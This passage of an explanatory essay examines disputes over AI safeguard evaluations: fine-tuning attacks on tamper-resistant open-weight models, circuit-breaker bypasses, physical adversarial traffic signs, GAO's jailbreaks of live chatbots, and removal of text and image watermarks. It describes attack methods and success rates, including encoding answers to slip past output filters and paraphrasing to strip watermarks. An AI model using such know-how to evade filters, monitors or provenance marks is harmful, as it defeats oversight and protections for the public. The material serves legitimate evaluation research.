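Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched the settings more systematically. They applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models and tried 40 settings for each combination, or 7,560 in all. To avoid counting attacks that merely wreck a model, they accepted a setting only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. Five of the models had extra safeguards, including TAR and circuit breakers. The researchers used the versions their developers had released, so the results could not be due to a faulty reimplementation.

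Each of these scores is the highest from a search, so some probably include a little luck, but luck could not produce scores this high for all 21 models. The result for TAR is less damaging than it looks because TamperBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while TAR's main claim was about weapons knowledge. TAR's developers had already reported weak refusal results, with jailbreaks succeeding on 63.9% of requests after fine-tuning.

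Kuo and colleagues also attacked TAR, but they trained their own TAR models by simulating attacks of 4 to 16 steps. The original developers had used 64 steps and found that longer simulations gave longer-lasting protection, so these results don't show how well the original TAR would have done. Even the version Kuo and colleagues trained held up better than SEAM on BeaverTails, where at least one of the 96 settings worked on 26% of requests.

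Their attack also falls outside the claim TAR's developers made, which was about fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues reply that anyone who can fine-tune a model can also use a simpler attack, and would probably try it first. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, similarly argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. Both are right about what users of an open-weight model need, but the narrower claim about fine-tuning can still be true.

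The number of steps is a poor measure of what an attacker can afford. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a different safeguard, which filters hazardous material out of the data before the model is first trained, and tests it with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps cost about $200 on the small models involved, so a limit of 500 steps would exclude very few attackers of such a model.

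Most leading open-weight models have no published safeguard test to dispute. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only one whose developer is known to have reported fine-tuning attacks carried out before release.

### Circuit breakers

Chosen settings can also explain disputes about safeguards that were never meant to resist fine-tuning. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a way to train a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. In one test, the attacker could alter the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, instead of changing the prompt's wording. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests against a Mistral model and 9.6% against a Llama 3 model.

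In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) changed how the attack searched for those numbers and got success rates of 57.2% and 51.7% on the two models. When they generated several answers per request and counted the attack as successful if any answer succeeded, the rate reached 100% on both. They spot-checked the judge's verdicts and thanked the original developers for their help. The developers do not appear to have published a formal reply.

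Only the rise to 57.2% and 51.7% shows that the original search was too weak. The rise to 100% also reflects best-of-k counting. Neither result shows that someone typing into a hosted chatbot would succeed, because they can't alter the numbers inside the model.

Critics also tested the method's effect on ordinary use. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4% to 38.5% on a large public collection. The prompts in that collection sound harmful, so the increase for typical users would be much smaller. The developers had reported little loss of usefulness on general benchmarks, and both results can be correct.

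### What one successful setting proves

TAR's original abstract claimed that no adversary could remove the safeguard within thousands of steps. A single attack setting that succeeds within that limit refutes this claim, no matter how many others fail.

A chosen setting can't establish a typical success rate. In Kuo and colleagues' BeaverTails results, at least one of the 96 settings worked on 73% of requests, but an attacker who picked one setting at random would succeed on only 4%.

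A successful attack can refute only claims whose threat model covers that attack. Tamirisa and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model with circuit breakers raised the jailbreak success rate from 1.4% to 84.8% of requests. This matters to anyone releasing such a model openly, but it doesn't refute a claim about resistance to prompts.

A lucky score doesn't refute a developer's claim either. If the claim is that no setting works more than 15% of the time, a best score of 18% from the 20 settings above doesn't count against it until the researcher repeats that score on fresh requests.

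A developer can also make a more limited claim, which Qi and colleagues compare to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives.

### Making the choices visible

The simplest remedy is for testers to publish every setting and seed they tried, with its result, including the failures. Readers can then work out the average, the worst case and the share of requests for which at least one setting broke the safeguard. They can also see when 20 supposedly different attacks are nearly the same, and average within each group of similar attacks before comparing groups. If the successful settings would help attackers, the testers can publish the scores and give the settings only to the developer.

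Even a full grid doesn't automatically give a typical rate. TamperBench's software concentrated its search on promising settings, so an average over all its runs would reflect that search rather than an ordinary attacker's results. Grids are also expensive. Most of the models in TamperBench have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and few groups could afford thousands of fine-tuning runs on a much larger one.

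Testers who search for the best setting should choose it on one set of requests and report its rate on another, as Kuo and colleagues did. They should also send the second set without any attack, to show how many requests the model answers anyway. For fine-tuning attacks, they should also run several seeds and report the range along with the average.

The developer and the researcher can also agree on the version, the active layers, the step limit and the number of seeds before anyone sees a result. This would help settle what remains of the TAR dispute. TAR's developers chose the 500-step limit after seeing their results, but another team could now commit to it in advance, add the schedule that worked best for Qi and colleagues, and run every attack with new seeds.

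## Does a break in the laboratory count against the deployed system?

When researchers break a safeguard in a laboratory, its developer can reply that the attack would fail in practice. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made that argument about self-driving cars in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. Other researchers had already printed adversarial images, photographed them from close up and found that a classifier still mislabelled the photographs. But a car approaching a stop sign sees it from many distances and angles, and Lu and colleagues suspected that an alteration to the sign would work from only a few.

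### Stop signs, a turtle and a baseball

They altered photographs of stop signs so that YOLO, a program that finds and names objects in a scene, would overlook them. They printed the altered signs on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign on the road. From 0.5 metres, the most effective of their three attacks cut YOLO's detection rate from 65% to 29%. From 1.5 metres, the attack made almost no difference because the camera could no longer pick up the fine pattern. YOLO detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones at that distance.

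They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, so a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would have stopped.

The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs from 1.5 metres, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. Attacks also didn't always weaken with distance. One alteration, which was designed against a traffic-sign classifier and had a coarser pattern, cut detections by 77% from 1.5 metres but only 30% from 0.5 metres. Lu and colleagues limited their claim to "current constructions" and asked whether anyone could design an alteration that worked from most viewpoints.

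Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that someone could. The usual attack searches for an altered image x′ that gets the wrong label y* from a single view. They searched for one that gets it on average over a whole distribution T of views:

max over x′ of E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T.

Here t is a random change of view, such as a rotation, a different distance or dimmer light, and P is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. The second term penalises visible differences d between the altered object and the original x, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The program draws new views at every step and follows the average gradient. Researchers later used this technique against the randomised defences described earlier.

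The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 images, and on average the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen to 96.4% of random views. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the figure was 83.4%. They also 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times. The classifier called a turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It called a baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten.

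These results refute the idea that a change of viewpoint always undoes an alteration, but the attackers had full access to an ordinary image classifier and never tested a car, so the results don't show that a car would miss a stop sign. Athalye and colleagues also found that an alteration generally has to be larger to work from a wider range of views. They therefore claimed too much when they said they had demonstrated "conclusively that adversarial examples are a practical concern in real-world systems". In December 2017, three of the four stop-sign researchers answered their own question in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They built physical objects that fooled YOLO and another standard detector, though the alterations had to be large.

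### Four cars on a rooftop

Researchers then turned to commercial products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. This shows that such attacks can work on a commercial system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked whether they work on commercial cars in general.

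The researchers borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular brands and tried three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two publicly available models and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs. This made 30 combinations of attack, public model and car function, and the researchers ran each one three times.

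Two of the thirty combinations worked every time, both on the same car's stop-sign function, and the rest never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where researchers had also tested the attacks on unfamiliar models. The attack with the highest published success rate did worst on the cars.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, as published | Combinations that worked on the cars |
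|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

A carmaker could cite the 28 failures, and an attack researcher could cite the two successes. The 6.67% average doesn't describe any of the cars, because three of them resisted every attack and two of the six stickers reliably hid a stop sign from the fourth. Three runs per entry are also very few, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single entry. By Wilson's interval, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 44%, and no successes in three with a rate as high as 56%.

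Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks because nobody had published the code. On academic models, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better, so poor copies probably don't explain the failures. The researchers ran the tests at 5 miles an hour on a sunny rooftop car park. Their estimate that the results apply to at least a third of US cars sold with sign recognition in 2023 is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, though they tested only one model from each of four.

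They also found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its location, even if it has been out of sight for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has only a 35% chance of hiding it throughout (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign with a 10% chance of fooling the car at each moment has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A test on single frames would make the hiding attack look far more effective than it is and the fake sign far less effective.

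Wang and colleagues calculate that the success rates of some published hiding attacks drop from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less once they account for memory, even when the attacker has full access to the model. They suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly on the cars. Their own results only partly fit this explanation, because the one car without memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that failed twice does remember stop signs.

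*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about object tracking, which links the objects a car detects from one frame to the next. Tracking made attacks harder, but carefully designed alterations still succeeded.

### What surrounds a chatbot

A hosted chatbot may also have safeguards outside its model. One classifier may screen requests before they reach the model, and another may screen answers before they reach the user, as with the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 described in a later section. A rate limit restricts how many requests one account can send in a given time, and the company may suspend accounts that keep asking for forbidden things. Developers told GAO that they also monitor how people use their models after release, and one said that it bars users who break its rules. When the company learns of a successful attack, it can patch the system.

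Suppose a jailbreak gets a harmful answer from the model alone on 40% of requests, and the product adds a filter that misses 5% of harmful answers. If the filter is equally likely to miss any harmful answer, the product fails on 2% of requests. A researcher who reports 40% as the product's failure rate overstates it twentyfold.

But the developer can't multiply the two rates either. The 5% may come from a test on plain English, while the jailbreak makes the model write half of its harmful answers in a code that the filter can't read. The filter then misses all of the encoded answers and 5% of the rest, and the product fails on 21% of requests. Real filters can be this uneven. WildGuard caught nearly all harmful answers until researchers surrounded them with harmless text.

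Before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models could run a political influence campaign without human help. It reported that the latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half without the safeguards. The completion rate without safeguards shows the models' capability, so critics shouldn't quote it as the product's failure rate. Anthropic shouldn't quote the refusals as evidence of resistance to jailbreaks either, because a model that refuses a direct request may still comply with a determined attacker.

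Account suspension can also make the deployed system harder to break than a downloaded model, to which a researcher can send thousands of requests without losing access. In the first section's example, an attacker had about an 18% chance of success before losing an account, and so would need five or six accounts on average to get one answer. Getting that many is hard if each account requires a verified identity, but trivial if it requires only a new email address.

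Monitoring after the fact doesn't lower the attack success rate, since the user already has the answer. It can still prevent harm if the company acts before the user does, and it can stop attacks that take many conversations.

Developers can also produce a misleadingly low failure rate by measuring it across all of their traffic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that violated its election rules in about 0.002% of them. If Claude had complied with half of those requests, Anthropic could still have said truthfully that 99.999% of conversations were free of such failures. Readers would learn something useful about ordinary users from that figure, but almost nothing about how well the safeguard resists people who want to break it.

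### GAO's tests of live services

GAO's covert tests avoided most of these problems because its staff attacked the services the public uses, with whatever layers the companies were running in spring 2026. After consulting experts, they chose two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They identified the four most used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and assigned each to a scenario at random, as Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains. The table of results in the summary GAO released on 18 November lists them only as Platforms A to D.

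Two platforms produced bomb plans and the other two produced plans to attack the grid, each in under twelve hours. To get them, the testers got past refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. A company therefore can't answer GAO by saying its live product has layers that a laboratory test leaves out.

The tests are much weaker evidence of how often attempts succeed. If the four runs were a random sample of attempts by similar testers on similar topics, Wilson's interval for the success rate would be 51% to 100%. For any one platform, with one success in one run, it would be 21% to 100%. But GAO chose the platforms for their popularity and the topics for their seriousness, so the runs weren't a random sample and don't justify even these wide ranges. Each run was also a long effort with many chances to try again, so a platform could have refused 99% of the testers' prompts and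 still failed the test.

The results also can't be used to rank the four companies, because each platform faced only one scenario and all four failed. Assigning scenarios to platforms at random stopped the staff from giving a platform the topic on which they expected it to do worst, but it couldn't make up for running each test only once.

GAO observed that the information "wasn't new," which may explain why such plans are difficult to block. A filter that checks one answer at a time may find only publicly available facts, while the danger comes from how the chatbot has combined them.

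A covert test can also leave some monitoring untested. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. A tester who stops when the plan is complete can't find out whether the company would have alerted the police before anyone carried out the plan. A company that believes it would have done so can check its records for the testers' accounts and say when its staff first noticed them.

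None of the companies' published replies identifies a layer that would have stopped the plans. Their officials generally told GAO that they would continue to improve the safety of their platforms.

### Voting answers and the developer interface

A chatbot's error rate can depend on whether testers use the public app or the developer interface, which programmers use to build a model into their own products. In 2026 Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a test of how seven AI services answer questions about the midterm elections, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing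 a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Gardner doesn't say whether those answers came from the public apps or from developer interfaces, and leaves the full methodology to a later report. If Claude's answers came from its developer interface, Anthropic could reply that some of the app's safeguards were inactive.

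That would be a plausible reply, since testers found such a difference in other companies' chatbots in 2024. Proof News tested chatbots on voting questions through their developer interfaces, and PBS reported that Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong. A Meta spokesman told Fortune (2024) that the findings were "meaningless" because they didn't match what a person would typically see. The testers then put a handful of the questions to the consumer versions. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* says that Meta AI and Gemini consistently gave stock answers that weren't very informative but weren't inaccurate. Anthropic had told the testers that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer interface later.

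So Meta had a point, though "meaningless" went too far. Other companies build products on the developer interface, and voters may use those products too. The second test was also small, and the testers had already shown the companies the questions, so the answers might have improved because the companies had fixed their responses to those particular questions.

A similar comparison would show whether the interface could explain Claude's errors in 2026. The nonprofit could put its questions to the same version of Claude in the public app and publish the results separately, with the date and the number of answers. A hundred answers would be enough for a rough check. If 33 were wrong, the 95% Wilson interval would be 25% to 43%, which would rule out the developer interface as the cause of most of the errors. If only five were wrong, the one-in-three figure wouldn't apply to app users.

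The voting test involved no attacker. Voters use whatever app is on their phone, so errors on a developer interface are weak evidence of the risk to them unless the app makes the same errors. But someone who wants help with a crime can choose the interface with the fewest safeguards, so a jailbreak that works only there still counts against the company's service as a whole, provided the attacker can get access to that interface.

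The same reasoning applies to old versions. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the news site Transformer used a long conversation to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and reported that its latest models refused nearly every task in its influence-campaign test. The findings are compatible because they concern different models, and because writing a plan is a different task from running a campaign. But Opus 4.6 was evidently still available in October 2026, and an attacker would have no reason to prefer the newer model.

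### When "it would not work in practice" is an answer

A developer who says another layer would have stopped the attack has to name that layer and say when it would have acted. A filter that blocks the answer and a reviewer who reads the conversation a week later give very different protection. The developer also has to say whether the layer runs in the app, on the developer interface, on older versions that customers can still select, and in other companies' products. For an open-weight model, the developer can't rely on a separate filter, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out.

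The developer should run the researcher's attack against the complete product and publish the result, along with the version tested, the date, the number of attempts and who or what judged them. If the developer has patched the system since the researcher made the claim, it has to test the version that was running then or produce logs from that time.

The researcher designed the old attack for a system without the extra layer, so rerunning it isn't enough. As with the image defences, somebody has to adapt it to the layer that supposedly stops it. The company can give the researcher an account on the live product and agree with them on how many requests count as a fair trial. If the defence relies on suspending accounts, the researcher must be allowed to lose some and open new ones as an attacker would, and the company should report how many accounts the attack used.

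The company should also disclose how many harmless requests the complete product refuses. A service can make fewer mistakes by answering fewer questions, and a filter that stops the attack in a demonstration may be too strict for the company to leave on for its customers. In the 2026 voting test, 32% of answers to Spanish questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

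Some of these details would help attackers. A company can keep them from the public and show them to an outside tester, who confirms whether the layer was running on the date in question and whether it stops the adapted attack.

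## How can a watermark be called both removed and reliable?

In 2023 two research teams reached opposite conclusions about the same text watermark, although their measurements conflict much less. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that repeated rewriting by another language model cut the share of watermarked passages the detector caught from 99.3% to 9.7%. The watermark's inventors maintained that rewriting weakens the signal but seldom destroys it, so the detector succeeds again once it has enough text. A third team took the inventors' side.

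### How the score depends on length

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scheme that uses a secret key and the previous token to choose a random "green list" before each new token. The model is then made slightly more likely to choose tokens on that list. Readers don't notice the preference, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

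If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, a person writing without the key will use about γT green tokens in a text of T tokens. For a text with G green tokens, the detector calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The score is the excess of green tokens, measured in standard deviations. Unwatermarked text scores about zero on average, and only about one in 30,000 such texts should score above 4. With a threshold of 4, the inventors' detector caught 98.4% of unaltered, watermarked passages of 200 tokens.

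Suppose γ is 0.25 and a paraphraser has reduced the share of green tokens in a watermarked text to 30%. The expected score is then 1.6 at 200 tokens and 4.0 at 1,200, because the excess of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while chance variation grows only in proportion to √T. The table shows how often the detector would catch such texts if tokens were independent. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%.

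| Tokens | Expected z | Caught with a threshold of 4 | Caught with a threshold of 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 | 1% | 26% |
| 600 | 2.8 | 13% | 68% |
| 1,200 | 4.0 | 50% | 94% |
| 2,400 | 5.7 | 94% | over 99% |

With a threshold of 4, a researcher who tested 200-token texts would report that paraphrasing removes the watermark, and a developer who tested 2,400-token texts would report that the watermark survives it. If paraphrasing lowered the green share from 30% to 27.5%, halving the excess over 25%, the length needed for an expected score of 4 would quadruple to 4,800 tokens. If it lowered the share to exactly 25%, the expected score would be zero at any length.

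A watermark is also harder to detect in text that leaves the model little choice of words. After "Barack", for example, a model will almost always write "Obama", whatever the green list contains. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) designed a different watermark in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*. In text that two models had written freely, they could detect it from 35 tokens, even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. A third model had less choice of words because it was answering instructions, and they detected the watermark in only about 25% of its responses, which had a median length of about 100 tokens.

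The threshold also determines how many human-written texts the detector wrongly flags. If 10,000 students write their own essays, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false accusations, while a threshold of 4 should produce fewer than one. In practice, the false positive rate is somewhat higher than the formula predicts, because a phrase that happens to be green counts again every time a writer repeats it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* recommends counting it only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that z-scores give more false positives than expected. A developer should therefore measure the false positive rate on real human writing.

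### One rewrite or five

Sadasivan and colleagues used watermarked models to extend 1,000 news articles by about 300 tokens each. They then ran the passages through paraphrasing models and set the detector to flag 1% of human-written passages. With a 13-billion-parameter watermarked model, the detector still caught 80.7% of passages after one rewrite by one paraphraser and 54.6% after one rewrite by another. After five successive rewrites, it caught fewer than 20%. Five rounds took about 36 seconds per passage.

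They also tested an attacker who could run the detector on all five versions and keep the one with the lowest score. This cut the detection rate to 4.0% for a smaller watermarked model. Five rewrites also reduced detection of Kuditipudi and colleagues' watermark, which doesn't use green lists, from 98.8% to 26.4%.

The rewritten passages didn't always keep their meaning. Human raters gave 70% of the first paraphraser's rewrites one of the top two marks for preserving content, but only 35% received the top mark, and the second-highest allowed minor factual changes. Some changes were more serious. In one published example, a boy's appendix operation becomes surgery for cancer. A spammer might accept that, but the rewrite would be useless to someone who needs an accurate medical report.

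The inventors responded in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-3.5 and a specialised paraphraser rewrite watermarked text, then measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen watermarked text higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. After paraphrasing, the AUROC stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600.

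In the same study, 14 graduate students rewrote passages by hand to try to remove the watermark, with gift certificates for the best. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark in their versions, at a threshold that allows one false positive in 100,000. If the study used the paper's standard setting of γ = 0.25, about 31.5% of the tokens in those versions were still green. People who rewrite a text tend to reuse names and stock phrases, which preserve some of the watermark.

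An AUROC of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a detection rate of 10%, because the two measures are on different scales. If scores for watermarked and human texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 means catching only about 30% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The same results could therefore support both "AUROC above 0.9" and "the detector misses most watermarked texts".

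The attacks also differed, since the 9.7% came from repeated rewriting. At 300 tokens and a 1% false positive rate, a detection rate of 9.7% implies an average score of about 1.0. If every passage kept the same slight excess of green tokens, the detector would catch half of them at about 1,500 tokens, or at about 4,500 with a score threshold of 4. If a few passages kept a strong signal and the rest kept none, longer texts would hardly improve detection. The published averages can't distinguish these cases, but each passage's scores at several lengths could.

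Both sides made concessions. Sadasivan and colleagues found that shorter passages were easier to attack and wrote that watermarks might be more reliable for tasks that need longer texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues accepted that a sufficiently motivated attacker can break a watermark, and that someone with the secret key and a good paraphraser can remove it completely. They defended watermarks mainly for tracking machine-written text when nobody is trying hard to hide it.

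### Does better writing make detection impossible?

Sadasivan and colleagues also offered a mathematical argument that covers every detector, including those that don't rely on a watermark. It uses the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

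A detector in effect picks out a set of texts to flag. It can't flag machine text more often than human text by a margin greater than TV, so

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

With a TV of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of machine texts. Adding up this limit over all false positive rates gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 limits the AUROC to about 0.6, and a TV of 0.5 limits it to about 0.88. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models get better at imitating people. They found that it did shrink with model size in the GPT-2 family, but this is weak evidence about later models, partly because they had to sort the whole vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation possible.

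The theorem is correct, but it can still allow near-perfect detection of watermarked text. A watermark deliberately makes machine text different from human text, so TV can be close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge this and apply the theorem to the paraphraser's output instead. If a paraphraser restates a passage just as people would, any detector must either miss its output or wrongly flag some of those people's writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such a paraphraser, and that even GPT-3.5 left traces of the watermark when it rewrote the output of a much weaker model. That reply depends on the paraphrasers of 2023, and a better one might leave fewer traces.

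Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) object in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to one sample at a time. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the samples are independent and the two sources differ at all, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², where TV is the single-sample TV, so halving that distance quadruples the number, just as halving the excess of green tokens did.

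In one experiment, using two independent passages instead of one raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Under the bell-curve assumption, a second passage should raise it only to about 0.81. The detector also trained on pairs of passages, so something besides the extra evidence probably helped. In another test, paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but performance still improved with length. These experiments used ordinary detectors and no watermark, so they support the argument about sample size but can't show how much of a watermark survives.

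Sadasivan and colleagues answered that it is often unrealistic to expect independent samples. Sentences in one document depend on each other, a teacher can't ask a student for several essays to check one, and a person may edit a bot's posts. Chakraborty and colleagues had extended their own theorem to dependent samples, showing that dependence raises the number of samples required but doesn't make detection impossible.

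The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether the rewritten text still has a detectable excess of green tokens, and on how much text from the same writer is available to test. A platform investigating a bot network may have 100,000 tokens, while a teacher with one 400-word essay has about 500. Paraphrasing could well defeat the watermark in the essay even if everything the inventors reported is right.

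### SynthID-Text and the choice of score

Google's SynthID-Text, which marks text from the Gemini chatbot, was the first such watermark in a large commercial product. It chooses each token through a knockout tournament between candidates, with up to 30 rounds, or layers. In each layer, a secret key gives the candidates random scores of 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher score wins. The chosen tokens therefore tend to have high scores, which a detector can look for.

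In an ICLR 2026 paper, *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang say they can "completely break" SynthID-Text. Their result applies to detectors that use the mean score, a simple average over all tokens and layers. They prove that extra layers help such a detector only up to a point. After enough layers, all the remaining candidates are the same token, so further layers add noise to the average but no signal. The detection rate eventually falls to the false positive rate, where the detector does no better than chance. Their attack exploits this without access to the model's internal workings.

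A longer version, *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026), also analyses the Bayesian score, which estimates the probability that a text has the watermark. Extra layers never reduce the detection rate under that score. Google used the Bayesian score for its published result, an 85% detection rate at 1% false positives for texts of 400 tokens, so the attack doesn't contradict that result. "Completely break" is fair for a detector that uses the mean score but too broad for SynthID-Text as a whole.

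*TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, argues that no principled threshold for the Bayesian score can guarantee, say, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. The score's accuracy also dropped sharply on unfamiliar kinds of text, so a developer would have to retrain the detector for each new setting. Google could use the Bayesian score to answer the attack, but would then have to show that its false positive rate stays low on the texts people actually submit.

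A tester's definition of removal can also hide successful attacks. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports that its most effective paraphraser succeeded against SynthID-Text on only 14% of samples. But it counted a success only if the mean score fell below 0.5, and unwatermarked text averaged 0.501, so even perfect removal would count as a success only about half the time. *MarkSec* (2026), which also tested SynthID-Text, set its thresholds between 0.510 and 0.523 for a 1% false positive rate. The two set-ups differ, so these thresholds can't simply replace the 0.5, but a text that scored 0.505 would probably have escaped a working detector, even though *Vaporizer* would count it as a failed attack.

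Researchers generally run such tests on the open version of SynthID-Text, and Google's products may behave differently. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a statistical test that can reveal a watermark without the key. The test easily detected SynthID-Text in an open model but did not detect it in text from Gemini's developer interface. This agreed with Google's statement that it had deployed the watermark in the Gemini app and website. Anyone who used the developer interface at that time could get unmarked text without removing a watermark.

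### When has an image lost its watermark?

Deleting every pixel removes any image watermark, so a fair test has to check both whether the detector misses the altered image and whether that same image is still usable. If the detector misses 80 of 100 altered images and viewers accept 60 of the 100 as good copies, the attack may have succeeded on anywhere from 40 to 60 of them. The viewers' standard also depends on the use, since a blurred copy may do for a hoax on social media but not for a print advertisement.

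*Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, a University of Waterloo announcement, says a tool called UnMarker can remove any AI image watermark, even if its user doesn't know how the watermark works, has no access to the detector, and doesn't know whether the image is watermarked. In tests, UnMarker worked more than 50% of the time on different AI models, including those with Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature, and left no visible difference in the images.

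These are serious results, because an attack that doesn't use the detector will work even if the developer keeps the detector secret. But "any watermark can be removed" means only that every kind of watermark can be removed from some images, and a success rate a little over 50% would leave the mark on nearly half of them. The announcement gives no separate rate for SynthID, and a combined figure could hide large differences between watermarks. The headline goes further than the evidence. A watermark that survives nearly half of deliberate attacks, and remains when nobody attacks it, offers some defence.

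Google could test the claim about SynthID by running its own detector on the images UnMarker has processed. It would have to publish how many still carried the watermark and let other people judge the images' quality. A general statement that SynthID resists editing wouldn't answer the claim, because ordinary cropping and compression are much milder than an attack designed to remove a watermark.

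### SynthID in 2026

In April 2026 a software developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID and to be able to strip its watermark from AI-generated images and add it to others. Weatherbed (2026) covered the claim for The Verge in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, with the subheading "Kind of, but not really." Google said the claim was untrue. AIChief's *Google's AI Watermark System Cracked* quotes Google spokesperson Myriam Khan: "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks."

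Because of the word "systematically", both sides could be right. If the tool removed the mark from some images and failed on most, the developer could say that removal is possible and Google could say that the tool doesn't do it reliably. The developer himself said that SynthID is meant to make misuse take so much effort or money that most people won't bother, not to be unbreakable. One working tool doesn't refute that claim unless it is also cheap and easy to use. AIChief reported that novices could not casually remove or insert the mark with the tool, but its writer had not verified the project independently.

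A few months later, SynthID had a public success. After Senator Mitch McConnell was admitted to hospital in June, a picture that appeared to show him in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found the SynthID mark in the picture and confirmed that AI had generated it. TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark had survived screenshots and reposting.

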